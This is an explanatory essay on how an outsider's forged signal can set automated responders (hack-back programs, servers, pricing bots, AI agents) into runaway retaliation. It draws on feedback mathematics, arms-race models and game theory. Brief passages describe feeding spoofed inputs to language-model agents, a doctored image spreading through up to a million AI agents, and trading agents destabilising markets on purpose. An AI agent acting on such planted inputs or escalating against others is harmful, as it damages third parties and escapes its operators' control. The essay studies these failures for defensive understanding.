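# Runaway escalation between automated systems set off by a third party's false signals

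## What third-party escalation is

Third-party escalation is a failure in which an outsider sends one automated system a false signal that causes it to act against another. The second system responds, and the two keep responding to each other after the outsider has gone. Parts of this pattern occur in computer networks, financial markets and military crises, but seldom all in one case.

In an invented example, a freight company and a payroll company each run a program that guards the company's network and may act at any hour without asking anyone. When the program detects an attack, it blocks the address the attack came from and looks up who owns that address. It then sends the owner's network a burst of junk traffic, twice the size of what arrived, to knock the attacking machine offline. Each company owns several hundred addresses and sends each burst from a new one, so blocking a single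 address does not stop the bursts.

An outsider now sends the payroll company one kilobyte of traffic that matches a known attack, with one of the freight company's addresses forged as the sender. The payroll company's program blocks that address and fires two kilobytes at the freight company, which has done nothing. The freight company's program detects a real attack from the payroll company's real address and fires back four kilobytes. The payroll company's program then receives a genuine attack from the company named in the forgery, and answers with eight kilobytes. The replies keep doubling, though the outsider sends nothing more. If each reply takes a quarter of a second, the twentieth is due five seconds after the forgery and would be about a gigabyte, if either company's line could carry it.

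The next morning, engineers at each company will find log entries showing that the other company attacked first. The freight company's log is correct, while the payroll company's log is wrong about the first attack but accurate in every later entry.

The least realistic part of the example is the companies' permission to fire. *On Hacking Back* (Schneier, 2025) quotes former US Justice Department attorney John Carlin, who defines a "hack back" as a response that includes a counterattack meant to engage, disable or collect evidence about an attacker. Carlin concluded that US law probably prohibits measures that reach into the hacker's own systems unless the government oversees or authorises them. That authorisation may now be coming. On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (Cooley, 2026), directs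 the government to let vetted companies run offensive operations against suspected foreign criminal hackers. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reported warnings about escalation and mistaken blame. The operations Cooley describes would still be under federal oversight, unlike a program that fires on its own.

A government may have planned such a program. In 2014 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden told *Wired* about MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency project. *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014) quotes a passage saying it would "automatically fire back, with no human involvement". Snowden worried that attackers could disguise where an attack came from. In remarks reprinted in The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, he said someone in China could make an attack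 appear to come from Russia, and "we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". This is one man's account of a system he described as still in development, so it is evidence that people have considered automatic counterattack, but not that anyone has put it into operation.

### Terms

Each company's program in the example is a *responder*, an automated system that acts on what it observes of another system without waiting for a person. The forged kilobyte is a *spoofed input*, a false signal made to look as if it came from a real source or reflected a real event. The *spoofer* is the third party who injects it. A *response rule* determines what a responder does based on what it observes. In the example, the rule is to block, look up the owner, and fire double.

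*Attribution* means deciding who caused an observed event. The only mistake the payroll company's program made was to attribute the forgery by reading the sender field. People with more time do not necessarily do much better. The National Academies' *Speculations on the Dynamics of Cyberconflict* says that attributing a cyberattack with confidence is very problematic, while deceiving the victim about who did it is easy by comparison. It adds that leaders already on bad terms will be inclined to think the worst of each other and may check less carefully. A designer who sets a lower alarm threshold for traffic from a known rival builds much the same bias into a program.

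A person wrote the rule in the example, but many newer responders learn their rules through training. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward, and its designers may not know how it will respond to an input unlike those it was trained on. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) proposed such agents for defending networks, while noting that nobody used them in practice at the time.

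A *language-model agent* is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, combined with software that lets it act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. Anyone who can add to what the agent observes can try to feed it a spoofed input.

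"Spoofing" has a wide meaning in security and a narrow one in markets. The US standards agency's glossary entry, NIST's *spoofing*, covers faking the sending address of a transmission, but also any "deliberate inducement of a user or resource to take incorrect action". This wider sense includes acts that involve no forged message, such as broadcasting satellite-navigation signals with a delay so that a receiver miscalculates its position. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions* section, in a clause that Congress added in 2010, defines spoofing in markets as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Such an order comes from the trader who placed it, and another trader can accept it while it stands. It is still a spoofed input in the wider sense, because it shows false demand, a wish to trade that nobody has. A fake news report can mislead a trading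 program just as well, but it is not spoofing under that clause.

### Four conditions

A case shows the full pattern when it meets four conditions.

1. *Outside input*: an outsider supplies a false input.
2. *Automatic response*: both systems respond without waiting for a person.
3. *Closed loop*: each system's response becomes the other's input.
4. *Persistence*: the exchange sustains itself or grows after the false input stops.

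Outside input requires both an outsider and a deception. If the intruder had attacked the payroll company from its own address, the program would have fired at the intruder, and the freight company would not have been involved. The outsider may also deceive both sides. In discussing what strategists call catalytic war, the National Academies chapter notes that an instigator might attack both parties and try to make each blame the other, to be more confident that the conflict will start.

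Automatic response is a matter of degree. Designers want it because attacks are fast. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), a NATO research group's workshop report, called for defensive agents that react "far faster than human reaction time". But Reid and colleagues point out that the software around an agent can also contain approval checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person agrees. One checkpoint on one side is enough to stop the exchange from being fully automatic, since the whole exchange then waits there. But if the operator approves every request within a second because the last five hundred were fine, the response is still effectively automatic.

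The closed loop is a case of feedback, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines as a system's output serving as part of its input, in a cycle that can amplify the system's behaviour or dampen it. The authors' best-known example is the 2010 flash crash in US shares. For a pair of responders there is an exact version. Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024), in *Loopy Hell(ow)*, studied internet servers that answer each other without end, and wrote each server's response rule as a function: server $A$, on receiving a packet $p$, sends back $A(p)$. Take some message $r$ that server $B$ might send. If

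$$B(A(r)) = r$$

then $A$'s answer to $r$ makes $B$ send $r$ again, and the exchange never ends. The spoofer has only to send $A$ a copy of $r$ with $B$'s address on it. A loop may also run through several different messages before it comes back to $r$. In Pan and colleagues' slides the first server receives gibberish and reports an unknown command. The second server has no provision for such a report, and replies that it is not implemented. To the first server "not implemented" is one more unknown command.

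Persistence depends on *loop gain*, the factor by which one pass through both responders multiplies a disturbance. Two servers that swap error messages of constant size and number produce an *echo*, an exchange that continues at the same strength. The two companies' programs double the traffic at each reply, which produces a *runaway escalation*, an exchange that grows until something outside the loop, such as the capacity of a cable, limits it. An investigator can test for persistence by removing the spoofer and checking whether the exchange continues.

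### Similar failures

An accidental malfunction can look identical to third-party escalation from inside the affected systems. Pan and colleagues describe routing loops, in which routers with faulty settings pass a packet round in a circle. These loops are usually accidental. The designers of the Internet Protocol expected them and gave every packet a counter that each router reduces by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. The counter can't stop two servers that keep answering each other, because every answer is a new packet with a fresh count. Third-party escalation differs from a malfunction in that it involves outside input, and this matters mostly for the repair. Engineers can fix a malfunction by correcting the faulty setting, whereas a spoofer whose first trick fails can look for another pair of systems. The distinction is not sharp, since an attacker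 can also exploit an accidental routing loop.

An attack on a single system may also use a forged sender but lack the closed loop. In an amplification attack, the attacker sends small queries to many servers under the victim's address, and the servers flood the victim with large replies. The victim does not answer in a way that draws more replies. Pan and colleagues stress that the attacker must therefore keep sending forged queries to sustain the attack.

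Arms races resemble third-party escalation more closely than they seem to, because they also have a closed loop and persist for years. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, explains them partly by the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Arms races differ in that people decide on each step and the weapons they respond to are real. Johnson also separates intentional escalation, where an actor knowingly crosses a line, from inadvertent escalation, where the line looked harmless from the actor's own side. The owners of the two companies are nearer to the inadvertent kind, since each believes that its program is only defending it. Johnson cautions that one crisis can mix several kinds, and a spoofer who fed false reports into a deliberate arms race would produce such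 a mixture.

In copying, many systems pick up the same error and behave alike. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which a single doctored image could infect up to a million AI agents, in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the population. An outsider supplied the false input and the agents passed it on automatically, but they did not retaliate against each other. Such an infection stops when there are no agents left to infect, whereas two systems that respond to each other can keep provoking each other indefinitely. Copying can also make escalation worse, because if a thousand companies bought the payroll company's program, all of them would be vulnerable to forged senders.

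### What the spoofer gains

Pan and colleagues write that an attacker could use a loop between the servers they studied to overload a network link, exhaust the servers themselves, or run up the bills of the network operators who carry the traffic. Outside computing, the motive may be money. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* raises the possibility, without reporting an observed case, that autonomous trading agents could set off instability as a deliberate strategy. The spoofer would then be a machine too. In the invented example, a competitor of both companies might want them offline, and a thief might want both security teams busy.

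This can take the spoofer very little effort, because the responders do the attacking. Pan and colleagues call their attack "almost cost-free". One forged packet starts a loop, the attacker needs no control over either server, and nothing prevents the attacker from starting many loops at once. The attacker does have to find two servers whose responses keep triggering each other, but the researchers identified about 296,000 vulnerable servers, which combine into billions of pairs. The spoofer can also avoid blame easily. The National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics* says that anonymity and plausible deniability make cyberattack suited to "instigating conflict between other parties". In an exchange like the one between the two companies, all but one of the hostile messages really do come from the company that appears to have sent them.

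The spoofer gives up control of the attack. An attacker who must keep sending traffic to sustain a flood can offer to stop it for a ransom, or call it off if it spreads too far. Once a loop between two responders is running, even the attackers are unable to stop it, according to a press release about the server study on the German science news service idw.

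## How feedback turns one false signal into a runaway exchange

Whether a false signal fades or starts a lasting exchange depends mostly on the loop gain, which we can find with a few lines of algebra. Suppose the payroll company's program responds to any attack with one $a$ times as large, and the freight company's program responds with one $b$ times as large. In the invented example, $a$ and $b$ were both two. A spoofer sends the payroll company one forged attack of size $s$ and does nothing more.

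The payroll company's program fires $as$ at the freight company, whose program answers with $b$ times that, or $abs$. The payroll company's program then fires $a$ times $abs$. One trip through both programs has turned $as$ into $ab$ times $as$, so the loop gain is $ab$. The real attacks add up to

$$as + abs + a^2bs + a^2b^2s + \dots = as(1+b)\left(1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots\right)$$

If $ab$ is below one, the series in the last bracket converges to $1/(1-ab)$, and the total is

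$$\frac{as(1+b)}{1-ab}$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, each program responds a little less aggressively than it was attacked, and the exchange dies out. But the two programs still produce a total of $9s$ in hostile traffic, nine times what the spoofer sent. With both at 0.99, the total is $99s$. When $ab$ equals one, each round is as strong as the last, and the total grows without limit.

With $a = b = 1.1$, the loop gain is 1.21, so the exchange grows by 21% per round trip. It doubles in about 3.6 round trips and grows roughly a thousandfold, or ten doublings, in about 36. At 10 milliseconds per round trip, that takes a little over a third of a second. At one day per round trip, which is plausible for two governments answering each other's moves, it takes about five weeks, which gives someone time to call the other side, even though the loop gain is the same.

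Stability depends only on the product $ab$, so a mild program can compensate for an aggressive one. If $a = 3$ and $b = 0.3$, the loop gain is 0.9 and the exchange fades. The total is then $39s$ if the spoofer deceives the aggressive program and $12s$ if it deceives the mild one. Neither company can work out the loop gain from its own settings alone. The payroll company's engineers know $a$ but not $b$, which is in the other company's configuration file.

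### Thresholds, ceilings and delay

Most real programs ignore small disturbances, since otherwise they would react to ordinary noise all day. Suppose both programs send back 1.1 times what they receive but ignore anything under one kilobyte. A 900-byte forgery then does nothing, but a one-kilobyte forgery starts a runaway. The threshold can hide this fault for years, until a large enough signal arrives. Without it, the first stray packet would set off the pair, and the engineers would probably find the fault soon after switching the programs on.

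A threshold also ensures that a fading exchange ends. If each program retaliates with 0.9 times as much data as it receives and the forgery is ten kilobytes, the twenty-second reply falls just under the one-kilobyte threshold, so the other program doesn't answer it.

Some programs send a reply of the same size regardless of what they receive. If two such programs each answer any attack with a ten-kilobyte burst, a one-kilobyte forgery sets off a ten-kilobyte reply, and the two keep exchanging bursts of that size. The endless loops between internet servers work this way.

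When a runaway exchange reaches its limit, it stops growing but continues at full strength. Each side sends as much as it can and receives as much as the other can send, which is more than enough to make its response rule call for the maximum again. Engineers who run large computer services call a related problem a metastable failure, in which an overload outlasts the surge that caused it.

The size of the forgery no longer matters by this stage, since $s$ only sets where the growth starts. The pair can stay in either of two states, silence or full strength, and the forgery moved it from silence to full strength. Exposing the forgery afterwards does not return the pair to silence unless somebody also changes a response rule. To end the exchange, someone has to cut the link until every reply in transit has expired, or reduce $a$ or $b$ until their product is below one.

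In this simple model, doubling the round-trip time halves the speed of a runaway but does not affect whether one occurs. Delay does affect whether one occurs once each side also restrains itself based on old information, as can happen in an arms race.

### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His arms-race model follows the arms levels $x$ and $y$ of two nations:

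$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - \alpha x + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - \beta y + h$$

Here $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each nation arms in response to the other, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure the fatigue and expense that hold it back, and $g$ and $h$ are standing grievances. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive the condition for a stable balance:

$$\alpha\beta > kl$$

If the second nation permanently added one unit of arms, the first would eventually settle $k/\alpha$ units higher. Likewise, the second would settle $l/\beta$ units higher if the first permanently added one unit. The product of these responses, $kl/\alpha\beta$, is the loop gain, and it is below one exactly when Richardson's condition holds.

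The condition does not include the grievances, $g$ and $h$. Two nations that are content with each other, so that both terms are negative, can still race if reaction outweighs restraint and they start above the balance point. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is "really only defensiveness". If he was right, a spoofer could start a race without creating hatred, by sending a false report of new weapons that pushes one nation past the balance point.

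Richardson tested the model on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He assumed for simplicity that the two alliances reacted alike, fitted a straight line to four points, and found that growth was proportional to the four nations' combined spending above about £195 million. The yearly figures in the lecture notes fit this pattern well, with the excess at about £4, 10, 20, 44 and 94 million, more than doubling every year.

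Four points on a line are weak evidence for a feedback loop, though. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that the same exponential growth could come from processes inside each country, such as a military-industrial complex, or from both countries reacting to a third. Smith reports that most surveys of later attempts to estimate the equations found limited evidence for stable relationships of this type. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down around the time both became nuclear powers. People set all of these budgets, so none of this is evidence about automatic responses.

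Smith quotes Richardson's remark that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The model may therefore fit programs with fixed response rules better than governments, which can deliberate before they respond.

Smith also notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. The same can happen with three programs that each answer every attack at 0.6 times its size and send that answer to both of the others. Any two alone have a loop gain of 0.36, so their exchange dies out. With all three running, each receives two attacks at a time and sends each of the others a combined answer 1.2 times the size of one attack. The exchange then grows by a fifth at every step, which testing the programs in pairs would not reveal.

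Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, worked out what a reaction lag does. In their version both nations act on information that is a time $\tau$ old, about their own arms as well as the other's. Even when $\alpha\beta > kl$, the balance is stable only if $\tau$ stays below a critical value. For two identical nations, with $k = l$ and $\alpha = \beta$, their formula simplifies to

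$$\tau < \frac{\pi}{2(\alpha + k)}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1 per year and $k$ is 0.9 per year, the limit is about ten months. Beyond that limit, each nation keeps cutting, and then keeps building, long after it should have stopped, and the swings get larger. An earlier analysis put the limit three times too high.

Faria and Martynyuk conclude that peace is impossible past some reaction time, even if both sides want it. Their mathematics supports this only if each side is late in noticing its own arms. If each side restrains itself according to its current arms and only its information about the other side is out of date, no lag can destabilise a pair that satisfies $\alpha\beta > kl$. An automated responder that limits itself by its current output therefore avoids this problem, but one that relies on an hour-old log of its output may not.

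### Two booksellers

Two real programs got into a runaway exchange on Amazon in 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in Eisen's biology laboratory went to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

Eisen watched the page for days and worked out both sellers' response rules. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, presumably to be the cheapest by a small margin. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered it, then keep the difference.

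Each rule makes some commercial sense, and profnath's alone would push prices down. But together the two multipliers give a loop gain of about 1.268, so both prices rose by 27% a day and doubled in just under three days. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, which is 1.270589 times as much. At 27% a day, a price would take about 51 days to climb from $134.97 back to the peak. If the original climb began near that price, nobody at either firm had checked the price of this book for about seven weeks.

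The case meets three of the four conditions. Both programs responded automatically, each one's output was the other's input, and the exchange kept growing until, as Eisen inferred, somebody noticed. It had no outside input and didn't need any, because neither rule had a threshold and any starting price would have grown. It also did almost no harm, since probably nobody paid the inflated prices. But once Eisen and friends worked out the pattern, they immediately began thinking of ways that outsiders like themselves could exploit sellers whose prices they could predict to five digits.

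### Tit-for-tat and the endless echo

Game theorists have studied the echo more than the runaway, mostly in the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect without seeing each other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does, but over many rounds, two players who keep cooperating score much more than two who keep defecting.

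*Tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous in the 1980s, when it won both of the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between submitted programs. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restored the 63 programs from the second tournament and reran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs.

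A tit-for-tat player answers one defection with one defection, so two of them have a loop gain of one. Suppose Alice and Bob are cooperating, and a spoofer makes one of Bob's cooperative moves look to Alice like a defection. Alice defects in the next round while Bob cooperates. In the round after that, Bob copies her defection and Alice copies his cooperation. They take turns defecting for as long as the game lasts. Each alternately scores 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

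If errors keep occurring, a second one can end the alternation, but it is equally likely to lead Alice and Bob into mutual defection, which only another error can end. In the long run they spend a quarter of the rounds cooperating, half taking turns and a quarter in mutual defection. They therefore cooperate in half of all moves, and the average payoff falls to 2.25. These long-run figures are the same whether one move in a hundred goes wrong or one in a million, but the decline takes longer when errors are rarer. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that the rule's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise.

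The damage is smaller when many different strategies play each other. When Knight and colleagues flipped one move in a hundred at random, cooperation across the whole tournament fell from 75% to 65%. The games averaged only 151 moves, and many strategies had ways to break a cycle of retaliation. One of these, a more complex variant of tit-for-tat with a mechanism for escaping alternating defections, finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues note that the original entrants might have built in more forgiveness if the rules had mentioned noise.

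### Contrition and forgiveness

To escape the echo, the systems need a rule with a loop gain below one, at least after a mistake. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) lists three approaches: contrition, generosity, and a different rule called Pavlov.

A contrite player who defects by mistake accepts one retaliation without answering it. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, describe this by giving each player a good or bad standing. A player loses good standing by defecting unprovoked, but not by defecting against someone in bad standing. If Alice defects by accident, she falls into bad standing and cooperates in the next round, while Bob defects once in punishment and stays in good standing. Then both cooperate again.

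This works well for accidents but fails when a defection is forged, because neither player knows of a mistake to be sorry for. Alice punishes Bob for something he did not do, Bob sees an unprovoked attack and punishes Alice, and the feud continues as it would under plain tit-for-tat. Boyd and Mathew (2021) attribute the problem to the players' conflicting beliefs about what happened. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, a political science paper, describes the same problem as each side thinking it is owed an apology. The freight and payroll companies are in exactly this position, since each company's logs show the other attacking first.

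More sophisticated forms of contrition don't help much. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, searched all 65,536 fixed rules that depend on the last two rounds and found one that recovers from mistakes, can take advantage of a player who always cooperates, and cannot itself be repeatedly exploited. It plays tit-for-tat, except that a player who has just made a mistake does the opposite of the other's last move until cooperation returns or the other defects twice in a row. Two such players are cooperating again within four rounds of a single accidental defection. By their table of moves, however, a single forged defection sends them into the same alternation as tit-for-tat, because the player who saw it retaliated correctly given what it saw. Only a further error gets them out, which Yi and colleagues accept because misperceptions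 may be rare enough.

Pavlov players cooperate if both made the same move in the last round and defect otherwise. After a forged defection, Alice defects once, then both players defect once, and then both cooperate again, so the forgery causes three real defections. But Pavlov is weak against someone who always defects, because it cooperates with them every other round. The defector averages 3 points a round, as much as from honest cooperation, and the Pavlov player averages half a point.

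Generosity acts directly on the gain. A generous tit-for-tat player, in the version that Boerlijst and colleagues describe, always returns cooperation but answers only two defections in three, at random. Each player's gain is then $2/3$ and the loop gain is $4/9$. Putting one forged defection into the pulse formula gives

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\left(1+\tfrac{2}{3}\right)}{1-\tfrac{4}{9}} = 2$$

so one false signal causes two real defections on average. A third of forgeries cause none at all, because Alice happens to forgive the first one. About one in 58 still causes ten or more.

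Alice can forgive one defection in three without making it profitable for Bob to cheat, but not one in two. Suppose Bob defects on purpose and then goes back to cooperating, whatever Alice does. He gains 2 points in the round he defects, getting 5 instead of 3. Two times in three Alice retaliates, and Bob then gets 0 instead of 3, so his expected loss is 2 points and he breaks even. If Alice forgave half of all defections, his expected loss would be only 1.5 points, and he could profit by cheating occasionally throughout the game. Molander's result that some generosity is safe holds only up to this limit. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, found the same tension across several strategies. The most forgiving generally did best under noise, but more forgiveness brought more exposure to exploitation.

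Forgiving even one defection in three lowers a player's score against a committed attacker. An attacker who defects every round averages about 2.33 points a round against this generous player, who averages 0.67. If the player used plain tit-for-tat instead, both would get 1 point a round after the first round.

If a player forgives by a fixed rule instead of at random, an attacker can predict when it will forgive. A *tit-for-two-tats* player retaliates only after two defections in a row, so one forgery has no effect. Three forgeries in a row cause two real defections by Alice, then one by Bob, and then the defections stop. But an opponent who knows the rule can defect every other round without being punished, averaging 4 points per round to the forgiving player's 1.5.

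Most of this theory treats errors as rare accidents, but a spoofer can forge signals as often as it likes. Boyd and Mathew note that nobody had shown that generous tit-for-tat or Pavlov sustains cooperation when players often misread each other. If Alice and Bob both play generous tit-for-tat and a spoofer makes all of Bob's moves look like defections, Alice defects in two rounds out of three and Bob in four out of nine. Once the forgeries stop, they usually cooperate again within a few rounds, unlike two tit-for-tat players, so the spoofer has to keep forging to keep them fighting.

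## Why a provocation by an outsider can work on both sides

Tit-for-tat responds to the other player's last move. Governments also act on what they expect the other side to do next, so an outsider can set two of them against each other before either has attacked. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) shows when this succeeds, using a game in which each side chooses only once.

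### The conflict game

Two sides each choose to be hawkish or dovish without seeing the other's choice. Being hawkish could mean sending troops to disputed territory or refusing to compromise in peace talks. A hawkish side loses $c$, an amount the other side doesn't know, but gains $\mu$ if the other is dovish. A dovish side loses $d$ if the other is hawkish.

| A side's choice | Payoff if the other is hawkish | Payoff if the other is dovish |
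|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | $-c$ | $\mu - c$ |
| Dovish | $-d$ | $0$ |

Suppose a side thinks the other will be hawkish with probability $p$. On average it gets $\mu(1-p) - c$ from being hawkish and $-dp$ from being dovish, so it does at least as well by being hawkish if

$$c \le \mu + (d-\mu)p$$

The other side reasons the same way. It has a cutoff $x$ of its own, and is hawkish if its cost is no higher than that. If $F(x)$ is the probability that a side's cost is $x$ or less, then $p = F(x)$, and the best response to a cutoff of $x$ is a cutoff of

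$$\mu + (d-\mu)F(x)$$

When $d$ is larger than $\mu$, a side loses more by being dovish against a hawkish opponent than it gains by being hawkish against a dovish one. The cutoff then rises with $F(x)$, so each side becomes more willing to be hawkish as it thinks the other is more likely to be. Economists call such actions *strategic complements*.

Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, with $\mu = 2$ and $d = 6$. A side with a cost below 2 is hawkish whatever it expects the other side to do, and one with a cost above 6 is always dovish. So 20% of sides are always hawks and 40% are always doves. The remaining 40% want to match the other side.

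Each side knows that the other is hawkish at least 20% of the time, which raises its own cutoff from 2 to 2.8. Each side should then expect the other to be hawkish 28% of the time, which raises the cutoff to 3.12, and so on. The cutoffs settle at 3.33, so each side is hawkish with probability 1/3. When a side is hawkish, there is a two-fifths chance that it would have preferred mutual peace and is hawkish only out of fear.

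If something convinces one side that the other will be hawkish with probability 0.9, its cutoff rises from 3.33 to 5.6, and it is hawkish 56% of the time. If the other side learns of this and adjusts, it will be hawkish 42% of the time. If the first side then adjusts in turn, its figure falls to 37%. The alarm fades because each side changes its own probability of being hawkish by only 0.4 of any change in the other's, so the gain around the full loop is 0.16.

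This calm depends on the wide spread of possible costs. If both sides knew that both costs were 4, each would want to be hawkish whenever it thought the other was more than 50% likely to be hawkish. Mutual peace and mutual aggression would both be stable, and one convincing false signal could move both sides from peace to aggression. Baliga and Sjöström rule this out by assuming that each side is uncertain enough about the other's cost.

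### A provocateur everyone recognises

Baliga and Sjöström then add a provocateur who, as everyone knows, wants side A to be hawkish and side B to be dovish. The provocateur knows A's cost and can only send a public message before the two sides choose. It seems both sides should ignore someone with such an obvious agenda.

But B can learn something from the message because the provocateur's agenda is obvious. The provocateur would rather keep B calm, so it has a reason to alarm B only if that will make A hawkish. When a provocation comes, B therefore concludes that A is about to be hawkish, and is hawkish too unless its own cost is above 6. A knows that B heard the message and now expects B to be hawkish with probability 0.6, which raises A's cutoff to 4.4. If A's cost is between about 3.4 and 4.4, A would have been dovish without the provocation and is hawkish after it. The provocateur speaks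 only in these cases, so B's conclusion is right. The message has to be public because it affects A only by changing what A expects B to do.

The provocateur does some harm even by staying silent. B infers from the silence that A is not one of the waverers, who would have been dovish if left alone, so B's cutoff is about 3.5 instead of 3.33. Across both cases, provocation and silence, the chance that both sides are dovish falls from 44% to 36%. Both sides are worse off on average whatever their costs, including an A that would have been hawkish anyway, because B is more often hawkish in return.

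Baliga and Sjöström apply this to the attacks on the Indian parliament in 2001 and on Mumbai in 2008, which they attribute to militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI. After Mumbai, Indian officials distinguished between the ISI and Pakistan's civilian government, which they believed was not involved. On this theory, the attacks were weak evidence that Pakistan's leaders were not committed hawks, since there would be no need to provoke a crisis if they were. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because nobody can observe the leaders' private costs.

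Provocation fails when actions are *strategic substitutes*, meaning that one side's aggression makes the other more likely to back down. This happens when $\mu$ is larger than $d$. If we swap the example's numbers, so that $\mu = 6$ and $d = 2$, each side is normally hawkish 43% of the time, but only 24% of the time if it expects the other side to be hawkish with probability 0.9. Alarming B would now make A back down, which the provocateur doesn't want, so it never does it. In a real conflict it can be hard to tell which case applies, and the two sides may differ. Baliga and Sjöström cite research by Jaeger and Paserman, which found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it.

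### Why one side can't simply ignore it

The historian David Fromkin argued in 1975 that terrorism wins only if its targets respond as the terrorists want, which the targets can always refuse to do. In the conflict game, a side that refuses alone ends up worse off. Suppose the game deducts 4 from a side's payoff for being hawkish, and a provocation has just occurred. B is certain that A will be hawkish, so B loses 4 by being hawkish and 6 by being dovish. A expects B to be hawkish 60% of the time, so A loses 3.2 on average by being hawkish and 3.6 by being dovish.

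Both sides would do better if they agreed to ignore the message, but neither can easily trust such an agreement. Even a side that plans to attack wants the other to be dovish, so an appeal for calm reveals nothing about the intentions behind it. Leaders may also lose support at home if they look weak after a provocation. Baliga and Sjöström show that if this loss is large enough, the peaceful outcome is no longer an equilibrium, even for two sides that could trust each other.

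### What changes when the message is forged

Spoofing differs from this kind of provocation in that the sender is hidden and the content is false. The provocateur in the game makes no false claim, and both sides end up with correct beliefs about each other. A spoofer makes A believe that B has attacked or is about to. In the example, a forgery that raises A's estimate of B's hawkishness to 0.9 makes A hawkish 56% of the time, although B's plans haven't changed. B may know nothing about the forgery until A acts on it.

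Hiding the sender also means that B can no longer ask why this particular person is speaking, which was its clue in the game. Baliga and Sjöström note that provocateurs gain more power when others cannot tell their actions from those of a country's leaders. They cite Daniel Ellsberg's account of US naval patrols sent into the Tonkin Gulf in January 1965 to provoke an attack. The North Vietnamese probably could not tell whether the top of the US government had approved the patrols.

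A spoofer may know much less about the two sides than the provocateur does. Baliga and Sjöström find that a provocateur who doesn't know A's cost is more likely to benefit from provoking when tensions are already high. In calmer times, the provocation may backfire, leaving B hawkish and A still dovish.

### A laboratory test

Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, tested whether an interested third party's public message could change two players' behaviour in a game like this one. They recruited 200 people at a university in Mexico City and paid them according to the points they scored. Two dovish players got 95 points each, and a dovish player facing a hawkish one got 10. A hawkish player got 95 against another hawkish player and 105 against a dovish one, minus a private cost drawn at random between 0 and 95. The instructions called the choices A and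 B so that players didn't have to think of themselves as hawkish.

In the first half of the experiment, 101 people played without a third party, 53 in groups with a provocateur, and 46 in groups with a peacemaker, who scored most when both players were dovish. The third party saw one player's cost and then publicly announced one of the two choices. Everyone knew how the third party scored points.

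The provocateurs did not behave as the theory predicts. They should have sent the hawkish message about 11% of the time, and only when the player's cost was in a middle range. They sent it about half the time, whatever the cost. Their messages therefore carried no information about the player, and perfectly rational players would have ignored them. The players responded to them anyway, as these figures show (adjusted for the players' own costs):

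| What the players heard | Chance of a hawkish choice |
|---|---|
| No third party | 36% |
| Hawkish message from a provocateur | 46% |
| Dovish message from a provocateur | 23% |
| Hawkish message from a peacemaker | 57% |
| Dovish message from a peacemaker | 15% |

The 57% comes from only 15 messages, since peacemakers rarely sent a hawkish one. Evdokimov and Garfagnini think the messages worked as *focal points*, an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. About 79% of players had costs that made matching the other player their best choice. If two such players each expect the other to follow the message, both do best by following it, even if the sender had bad motives and no useful information.

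A known provocateur's message did influence both players, but not for the reason Baliga and Sjöström gave. Provocateurs also did not increase conflict overall. Players were hawkish 34% of the time with a provocateur and 36% without one, because the dovish messages offset the hawkish ones. Players who first spent 12 paid rounds without a third party still responded to provocateurs, but not to peacemakers.

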